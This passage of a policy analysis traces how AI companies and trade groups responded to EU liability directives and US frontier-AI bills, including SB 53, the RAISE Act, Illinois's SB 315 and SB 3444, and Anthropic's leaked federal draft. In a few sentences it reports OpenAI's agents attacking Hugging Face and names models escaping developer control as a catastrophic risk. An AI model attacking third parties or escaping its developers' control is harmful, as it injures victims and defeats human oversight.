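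### Opposition and withdrawal

The Commission had already softened the proposal to suit businesses. It received 233 responses to a public consultation that ended in January 2022, and most businesses that responded called strict liability for AI disproportionate. Easing the burden of proof was more popular, especially among smaller companies. The Commission therefore chose presumptions that a defendant could rebut, and put off deciding on strict liability for at least five years.

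Industry groups still opposed it. On January 17, 2025, eight digital lobbies complained in one statement about both the AI Act's short deadlines and the liability proposal, which they said would add a layer of regulation "that may not be necessary" (Agence Europe's *Digital lobbies believe AI Act's "overly complex" implementation risks penalising EU*). Later that month, twelve associations asked for the proposal to be withdrawn (MedTech Europe's *Industry Coalition Calls for Withdrawal of AI Liability Directive*, 2025). They included BSA and the European branch of CCIA, both of which had opposed SB 1047, but also groups representing drug companies and medical-device makers.

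The twelve associations made four main arguments:

- The proposal would add complexity and discourage investment in AI.
- The Product Liability Directive had just extended liability to AI, and the EU should test it before adding anything else.
- Many national liability laws already covered AI, and several other EU laws applied to it.
- The proposal could disrupt the contracts by which businesses divide liability among themselves.

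The second argument was the best of the four because the two directives did overlap, though only partly. For example, the Product Liability Directive would not help the rejected engineer, because she lost income without suffering any physical injury.

Consumer and digital-rights groups defended separate liability rules. In April 2025, after the Commission had announced it would withdraw the proposal, the consumer organization BEUC, Article 19, Mozilla and others signed a letter asking for new rules to fill the gap, Euronews reported. Mozilla had objected to SB 1047 the year before, so opposing that bill did not always mean opposing liability for AI. Axel Voss, a center-right German member of the European Parliament, also worried about the overlap but thought there were enough gaps to justify continuing with the proposal, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*.

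The Commission announced on February 11, 2025 that it planned to withdraw the AI Liability Directive, less than two weeks after the twelve associations had asked it to. IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* quotes the official reason, "No foreseeable agreement". The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October.

The lobbying was probably not decisive. The European Parliament's official summary of the file, *AI liability directive*, records only preliminary discussions among the member states and says that Parliament's internal market committee had called the proposal premature and unnecessary. US Vice President JD Vance had just criticized European AI regulation at a summit in Paris. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) suggests that American opposition may have influenced the decision, although the proposal's prospects were already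 poor.

### Strict liability for software

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a 1985 product liability law. Lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product under the old law. The new one explicitly includes software, whether people install it or use it over the internet, and treats companies that provide AI systems as manufacturers.

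An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A company that designs a product that can develop unexpected behavior remains liable for harm the behavior causes. It can also be liable for a faulty update, or for failing to supply a necessary safety update, while it still controls the software.

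The directive also includes much of what the AI Liability Directive would have offered. Courts can order disclosure for any product, not just high-risk AI. They must presume a defect if the manufacturer withholds relevant evidence, or if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. A breach of an AI Act duty could therefore still help a physically injured person's claim, if that duty counts as a product safety rule.

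Several of these provisions resemble the ones that trade groups attacked in California. A third party's contribution to the harm, for example by exploiting a security flaw, doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability. The manufacturer can't avoid liability by contract, and member states can't cap the damages. If a defective AI system injured 50,000 people and each was entitled to €200,000, the damages would total €10 billion. The AI Act, by contrast, caps the fines for breaking its rules on general-purpose models.

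However, the directive would probably have addressed the trade groups' complaint about the engine and the car. A component supplier is liable only if the component itself is defective. It also has a defense if the fault lies in the finished product's design or in the instructions it received from that product's manufacturer. Any manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific knowledge available while it controlled the product.

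### What the product law leaves out

Only individuals can claim under the Product Liability Directive, as the table shows.

| | AI Liability Directive | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| What the claimant must prove | Fault, harm and causation, with some help from presumptions | Defect, harm and causation, with some help from presumptions |
| Who can claim | Any victim, including a company | Individuals |
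| Harm covered | Any kind that national law compensates | Death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), and damage to certain property and data |
| Access to evidence | High-risk AI systems | All products |
| Outcome | Withdrawn in 2025 | Applies to products marketed from December 9, 2026 |

Claims cannot cover property used only for work, or data used for work. Invasions of privacy, discrimination and purely financial losses are not grounds for a claim by themselves. If an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down a power company, the family of a patient who died because of the blackout might have a claim, but the company would have to seek compensation for its losses under other laws. SB 1047, by contrast, counted $500 million of damage from such an attack as a critical harm, whoever suffered it.

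The directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. It is less clear whether this exemption covers a company that gives away model weights to promote its business. The European Union treats software as commercial if it is supplied in exchange for money or, in most cases, personal data, but a download may require neither. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, a post on an Austrian software maker's blog, guesses that the business context matters more than the fact that the software is free.

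Chatbots raise another problem because the directive does not treat information as a product. Suppose a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of medicine. The developer could argue that information injured the patient, as a bad medical book might injure its reader. The patient could reply that the software was unsafe because it gave that advice, and a court would have to decide which description fits.

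### Implementation in the member states

Few countries passed laws to implement the directive early. By September 2026, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, and twelve other countries had drafts, according to Baird (2026). Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* lists Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain as having made no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law on October 8. Januschewsky reports that Austria's justice ministry sent a draft to parliament later that month, but that the government had not introduced a bill as of December 4.

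Delays could matter to victims, because people generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their country has implemented it. The national laws may also differ. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that the drafts already differed on disclosure, non-material damage and the defense for undiscoverable defects. That defense is especially important for frontier developers, who may not learn everything a model can do until after its release.

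### Why did the stricter law survive?

The campaign against the AI Liability Directive fits the view that companies resist liability most. Twelve associations wanted the proposal scrapped, although it would have created no new safety duty. But they objected mostly to complexity and overlap, which companies also complained about in compliance laws. The eight digital lobbies treated the liability proposal and the AI Act's deadlines as parts of the same regulatory burden.

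The Product Liability Directive is harder to reconcile with that view, since it imposes strict liability without a cap. Industry did not necessarily welcome it, as most businesses in the consultation had called strict liability for AI disproportionate. But because the directive was already in force by January 2025, the associations could cite it as a reason to reject the other proposal without giving anything up. *Joint statement* (2025), from the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU (AmCham EU), made the same argument.

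The directive's general scope may have protected it. It covers kettles as well as AI, so software companies seeking an exemption would have had to explain why they deserved better treatment than other manufacturers. It also updated an almost 40-year-old system of strict liability, which probably made the change seem less radical. But existing liability does not always reassure companies. The trade groups fought SB 1047 even though Wiener argued that developers already faced liability for negligence.

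Companies may also have paid less attention to the product law. Januschewsky writes that hardly anyone in Austria knew about it five days before it was due to apply, and argues that it matters more to small software businesses than the AI Act does. Inattention is a plausible explanation for small companies, but a poor one for BSA and CCIA, which employ people to follow such laws.

Timing probably also helped the product law pass. The EU finished it in October 2024, before the Commission made simplifying regulation a priority, while the AI proposal was still in preliminary talks. If their timing had been reversed, the product law, which was stricter, might have failed instead.

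The most revealing difference may be the kind of damage each law covers. The product law mostly protects individuals from physical harm, whereas the AI Liability Directive would also have helped companies recover financial losses. After a cyberattack, claims for such losses could be the largest a frontier developer faces. The associations complained that the proposal would upset liability arrangements between businesses, and Andreessen Horowitz likewise stressed that American negligence law often excludes purely financial losses. Companies might therefore tolerate strict liability for injuries but resist a milder rule that exposed them to claims from other businesses, although none of the associations said so directly.

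## How have companies treated later US bills?

The main state laws that followed SB 1047 left out its liability rule. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both from 2025, and Illinois's SB 315, from 2026, rely mostly on disclosure. The largest developers must publish safety frameworks, follow them and report serious incidents. Anthropic welcomed these laws and OpenAI eventually did too, but the trade groups kept objecting and some of the industry's main funders began spending on elections. This continued opposition suggests that liability was not the industry's only objection to SB 1047.

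### SB 53

The main duties in SB 53, which Wiener also wrote, apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and have over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, publish a report with each new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law sets no standard that the framework must meet, and it has no duty of reasonable care, no ban on releasing a dangerous model and no shutdown requirement.

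Opponents still pushed for a weaker bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis from September, lists changes that legislators made to address their concerns. Among other things, they:

- dropped the independent audits that were due to start in 2030;
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
- raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million;
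- removed contractors from the whistleblower protections;
- took away the attorney general's power to change which developers the bill covered;
- limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

The audits had been in the bill for less than two months. An earlier analysis by the same committee, *SB 53* (2025), shows that the committee added them in July on the advice of the experts Newsom had convened after his veto.

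It is unclear who requested which change. The San Francisco Public Press asked Wiener's staff, who said they could not answer. The talks had involved the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups and academics. Anthropic gave technical advice, and Wiener met with TechNet, a trade group for large technology companies.

The narrower reporting rule mattered a year later, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The July text required a report when a developer's loss of control of a model caused death, injury or property damage. The September text removed property damage from that list. Under the July text, the state could at least have argued that OpenAI had to report the attack. Companies could evidently benefit from weakening a compliance duty, even in a bill that gave victims no right to sue.

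The $1 million penalty is for failing to publish a document, report an incident or follow the framework, and victims' families could still sue for negligence. The Public Press's calculation that the penalty comes to $20,000 per life for an event that kills 50 people is therefore misleading. But the penalty is small. It is 0.01% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, compared with up to 3% under the AI Act.

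### What the trade groups still disliked

The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet said they would oppose SB 53 unless legislators amended it. In their letter, they called a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error "excessive" and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. They also objected to the whistleblower rules and to sending the state a summary of internal risk assessments every three months. The passages the committee quotes from the letter do not mention damages or lawsuits by victims. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* describes a shift in companies' complaints, from liability in 2024 to paperwork, trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws. Companies mostly took their complaints about SB 53 to Wiener's office rather than making them in public.

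The groups raised one of the main objections to SB 1047 again, in a different form, when they asked for SB 53 to say that a developer's obligations end once an unaffiliated party has substantially modified its model. In 2024 they had described the problem as liability for other people's conduct. SB 53 had no such liability, so they must have objected at least partly to making developers responsible for modified models at all.

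Opponents also complained that SB 53 ignored small companies with powerful models, such as China's DeepSeek. This fits their 2024 view that size is a poor guide to risk, but it conflicts with another amendment that legislators made for them, which raised the revenue threshold and so exempted more companies from the main duties.

Opposition to SB 53 was weaker than opposition to SB 1047. The Public Press reports that 165 companies and organizations registered against SB 1047. The committee's September list for SB 53 has nine opponents, four of which would have dropped their opposition if they got the amendments they wanted, though the committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. The California Chamber of Commerce had told Newsom there was "no fixing" SB 1047, so its request for amendments to SB 53 was a substantive change. Removing liability may have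 weakened the opposition, but SB 53 also lacked the shutdown duty, the cloud duties and the release ban.

### How the developers responded to SB 53

In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic favorably compared the bill's disclosure rules with "the prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". It said the bill would make existing practices at Anthropic and other leading developers legally binding, and would stop companies from cutting back on safety to compete. Such a law costs little for a company that already complies, and it prevents rivals from doing less. But Anthropic's criticism of SB 1047 matches its position in 2024, when it preferred liability after harm to standards written by the state.

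OpenAI wrote to Newsom without naming SB 53. It asked him to treat companies as complying with state safety rules if they met federal or European standards, according to *California lawmakers pass AI safety bill SB 53*. Legislators granted part of this request by letting the state designate federal rules that are at least as strict as its own incident-reporting rules, which companies can then follow instead. They allowed no such option for European rules. Google took no public position.

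OpenAI publicly backed SB 53 in August 2026, nearly a year after Newsom signed the bill. It said it wanted to "raise the safety and security bar across the industry", Fortune (2026) reported. One expert told the magazine that the move might also protect OpenAI's lead by creating an obstacle for competitors. The endorsement came a month after the Hugging Face attack, when OpenAI had an obvious reason to look responsible. Supporting a law that already applied to it also required very little of the company.

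### New York drops its release ban

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a provision much closer to SB 1047. The provision would have banned developers from deploying a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Penalties could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

The industry lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul over New York's RAISE Act, and she first proposed replacing nearly all of its text with California's. Legislators kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a new enforcement office. Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the condition that they drop the release ban and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, which they agreed to do. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) reprints a Transformer report that legislators had also removed an audit requirement because of industry opposition.

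OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for the law that resulted. The release ban had been removed by then, so their support doesn't show whether they would have accepted it. The ban was the part of the original bill most like liability, because a court would have had to decide which risks were unreasonable. But the industry also got the audits removed, and those are a compliance duty, so the changes don't show that liability in particular was the problem.

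### Illinois brings back the audits

SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, is a better test of how much companies mind audits. It closely follows the California and New York laws but also requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028 under the Senate's version. The auditor checks whether the company has followed its own framework and met its disclosure duties. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the results.

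OpenAI and Anthropic testified in favor of the Illinois bill, according to *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (Schweikert, 2026). The Senate passed it 52–5 and the House passed it unanimously. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, making Illinois the first state to require such audits, according to *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (Crowell & Moring, 2026).

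In 2024, Anthropic worried that California would use audits to set detailed safety standards. SB 315 has no duty of reasonable care, so its auditors mostly check whether a company did what it promised. Anthropic seems to have been worried about who would set the standards rather than about outside audits themselves.

TechNet still opposed the audits. It said Illinois would ask private companies to make "highly subjective determinations" about safety without national standards. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, called audits an "expensive requirement" for firms with few or no lawyers. Only companies with more than $500 million in revenue need an audit, which Kudon said was "not that much money" in a fast-growing industry. His argument is weak, because a company of that size can afford a lawyer.

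Legislators also amended SB 315 to clarify that it created no civil liability. Requests from several parties, including Anthropic, shaped the amendments, but it is unclear who asked for this clause. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the act creates no private right of action, so victims can't sue under it. MS Law Group's *Illinois takes aim at frontier AI* reports that only the attorney general can enforce it. The clause is much narrower than a liability shield because it leaves existing negligence law in place.

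| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York), as agreed | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | None | Removed | None |
| Outside audits | Planned for 2030, then removed | Removed | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Anthropic | Supported | Supported | Supported |
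| OpenAI | Asked for alternatives in 2025; supported in 2026 | Supported | Supported |

### Super PACs and preemption

Some of the opposition moved from statehouses to elections. In November 2025, while Hochul was still deciding on the RAISE Act, a super PAC called Leading the Future said it would campaign against Alex Bores, the Assembly member who had sponsored the act and was running for Congress. Super PACs can spend unlimited amounts on elections but can't give money to candidates. The group's backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who funded it while OpenAI was expressing support for the act.

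Meta started its own super PAC. *California's newly signed AI law* cites a New York Times report that Meta and Andreessen Horowitz had pledged up to $200 million to two super PACs supporting politicians friendly to the industry. The pledge covered many races, so it does not show how much anyone spent against Bores.

The $200 million is 200 times SB 53's maximum penalty, so the penalties in the new state laws can't explain spending on that scale. The funders are more likely trying to prevent stricter laws, or to elect a Congress that will override state ones. They may also care about other AI policies unrelated to catastrophic risk.

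Companies have pushed for federal preemption for some time. OpenAI's main objection to SB 1047 was that frontier AI was a federal responsibility. In 2025, Andreessen Horowitz argued that AI bills in California and New York risked violating constitutional limits on regulating interstate commerce. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome" national policy.

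The usual argument for preemption, that companies can't comply with 50 different laws, is reasonable but weaker when the laws are nearly the same. Crowell & Moring describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as essentially a national framework, though Kudon complained that Illinois had undermined this uniformity by adding audits. A developer that follows the Illinois rules will already be doing most of what the other two states require, so the extra burden comes mainly from Illinois, the strictest of the three.

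Preemption is also not specific to liability, since a federal law could override state disclosure rules and still allow negligence suits, or do the reverse. The state laws that the 2026 federal drafts (discussed below) could override are mostly the disclosure laws that Anthropic and OpenAI had supported.

### A liability shield for catastrophes

While Illinois legislators were working on audits, OpenAI backed another bill in the state that would have greatly weakened liability. State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444 on February 4, 2026, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. The bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have protected frontier developers from liability for "critical harms". It defined these as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property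 damage, caused either by a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by a model acting on its own in a way that would be criminal for a human.

To qualify for the shield, a developer normally had to:

- not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly;
- have published a safety and security protocol and followed it before releasing the model;
- have published a transparency report when it released the model.

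A developer that was merely careless would have owed nothing. The bill would thus have removed ordinary negligence liability for these harms.

The shield would also have created a strange incentive, because a developer's liability would have disappeared once the harm was large enough to count as critical. Suppose a careless developer's model causes an accident of this kind and a court would award each victim $5 million. With 99 victims, the harm is below the threshold and the developer owes $495 million, but with 100 it owes nothing.

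Schwartzstein and Shleifer's argument for letting compliance rule out liability depends on a regulator setting a good standard in advance, so it offers little support for the liability shield in SB 3444. Under that bill, the developer would have written its own protocol and published only a "high-level summary" of its tests, thresholds and safeguards. It would have received the same immunity for a weak protocol as for a strong one, as long as the protocol covered the topics listed in the bill.

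### Trading European compliance for immunity

Under Illinois's SB 3444, a developer with a protocol similar to the one in the bill could also have agreed to be bound by safety and security requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU AI Act. The state would then have treated the developer as meeting the conditions for immunity. Article 56 provides for codes of practice, so this effectively meant the safety chapter of the EU's Code. The developer could also have qualified by agreeing to let a federal agency evaluate its models.

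Under the European route, a developer only had to agree to be bound, whereas the ordinary route required it to follow its protocol before release. A company that signed the Code and then neglected it might have had trouble with the European Commission, but could apparently have kept its immunity in Illinois. Read literally, the clause might even have protected a reckless developer, because it treated the developer as complying with the whole subsection, including the part about recklessness. A court would probably have avoided that result by applying the clause only to the publication requirements.

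The same signature would have protected the company far more in Illinois than in Europe. In Illinois, it could have kept the company from having to pay for a disaster that killed thousands of people, while the European Commission can still fine a signatory.

The immunity offer is an imperfect test of whether companies would accept compliance duties in exchange for less liability, because most leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had already signed the Code's safety chapter. These companies would have had to do almost nothing extra to get immunity, so even one that barely worried about liability had reason to accept. Anthropic's refusal is therefore more informative than OpenAI's support.

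### OpenAI and Anthropic disagree

According to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), Anthropic opposed SB 3444, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". It supported SB 3261, which combined a public safety plan with child protection. Munis reports that SB 3261 would also have made developers liable if their models caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Anthropic later supported SB 315, which Transformer describes as a later version of SB 3261, although SB 315 focuses on catastrophic risks and creates no civil liability.

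Legal scholars sharply criticized the shield. Anat Lior of Drexel University told Munis that liability for highly dangerous activities typically doesn't depend on the company's state of mind, and that intent would be very hard to prove in cases involving AI. Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible" because companies would get nearly total protection in return for a very weak requirement.

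In April, an OpenAI spokesperson told Wired that the company supported the bill's approach because it reduced the risk of serious harm while getting the technology to people and businesses. In May, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer wrote to the Illinois Senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* quotes Niedermeyer's explanation that OpenAI had backed the bill as a step toward consistent national rules and had said nothing about the safe harbor. Niedermeyer wrote that some people had mistaken this silence for support.

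The disavowal is clear, but the explanation is hard to reconcile with the bill. SB 3444 made publishing a protocol and a transparency report a condition of the shield, not a requirement for all developers, so a company that did not publish them would only have lost its immunity. Without the shield, the bill would have contained almost nothing to support except a ban on false statements in certificates about federal agreements.

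OpenAI may have been more interested in the clauses that accepted European, federal or other states' rules in place of the bill's own. It had asked Newsom for something similar a year earlier, which gives this explanation some support. But a company that strongly objected to immunity for mass casualties would presumably have said so when it first testified.

OpenAI disavowed the liability shield in SB 3444 after public criticism, but it had little to lose by then. The Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments committee on May 22, 2026, the last action recorded in BillTrack50's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026). OpenAI's support for SB 315 is better evidence of a real change, because that bill became law and requires OpenAI to pay for annual audits.

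### The FRONTIER Act and the Senate draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It would require independent evaluators who meet federal standards to assess developers' models and practices for catastrophic risk. In return, it would override state laws on frontier AI, such as SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. The bill was still before Congress in late October.

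Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill with two features that recall SB 1047. According to a Reuters report described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), developers would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. A company could challenge the government's decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

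No text of the bill had been published as of September 14, and negotiators were still discussing how much power the government should have and who would run the safety tests. Companies' reactions will depend on how the duty of care works. If victims could sue over a breach, the bill would create federal liability. If a breach could only lead to a blocked release, the bill would be closer to a licensing system, which worries companies for different reasons.

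### Anthropic's leaked draft

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. The bill is unusually direct evidence of what the company wants, because Anthropic wrote it and did not intend the public to see it. But it is also a starting position for negotiation, and it may reflect what Anthropic thought Congress would pass.

Anthropic's leaked draft bill would let the government stop a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent and involved more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend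 the model. Independent evaluators would register with the department and report imminent risks to it within 72 hours.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, collects the main criticisms:

- Evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.
- The court would not defer to the Commerce Department or the evaluators. It would have to consider how blocking a model might harm the developer, its users and the public, but the draft did not tell it to consider the harm from leaving the model available.
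- The department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, so any stricter rule would need a new act of Congress.
- The draft would override state laws on frontier AI and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

Nathan Calvin, by then at the advocacy group Encode, said that the last of these would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model. This seems right, because a state attorney general can already ask a court to stop conduct that endangers the public, as California did when it sued OpenAI a month later. Under Anthropic's draft, a state court could not have suspended a model for that reason.

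Hashim attributes the draft partly to Anthropic's experience as the target of a "capricious" executive branch. A company in that position has good reason to want a judge to review any order against it without deferring to the government, but that does not justify telling the court about only one side's harms.

The restrictions also fit Anthropic's position in 2024, when it opposed most enforcement before harm occurred and detailed state standards while safety science was immature. But immature science is a reason to make rules easy to revise, and the draft would have barred the department from writing standards even after the science improved.

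Hashim considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, escaped models and AI systems that automate AI research. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft's preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later policy proposals would address some of the other criticisms.

### Company by company

Anthropic has been the most consistent company. It has accepted disclosure, incident reports, audits and some new liability, and it opposed a liability shield that would have saved it money after a catastrophe. This is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if fear of liability drove its opposition to bills. Since 2024, it has resisted government power to set safety standards or stop a model before harm is imminent.

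OpenAI's record is more mixed. It objected to SB 1047 on the grounds that the issue belonged to the federal government, asked California to accept other governments' rules, and then supported SB 315 as part of a national standard. A preference for one set of rules explains most of these positions. Its support for SB 3444 is the strongest sign that it also wanted protection from liability, but it stopped backing the bill's liability shield within weeks, when the bill became embarrassing.

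Meta and Andreessen Horowitz pledged large sums to super PACs even as states dropped liability from their bills, so liability can't be their only concern. Both have a stake in open-weight models or start-ups and may expect disclosure laws to lead to stricter ones. Google's silence on SB 53 shows only that it did not think the bill was worth a public fight.
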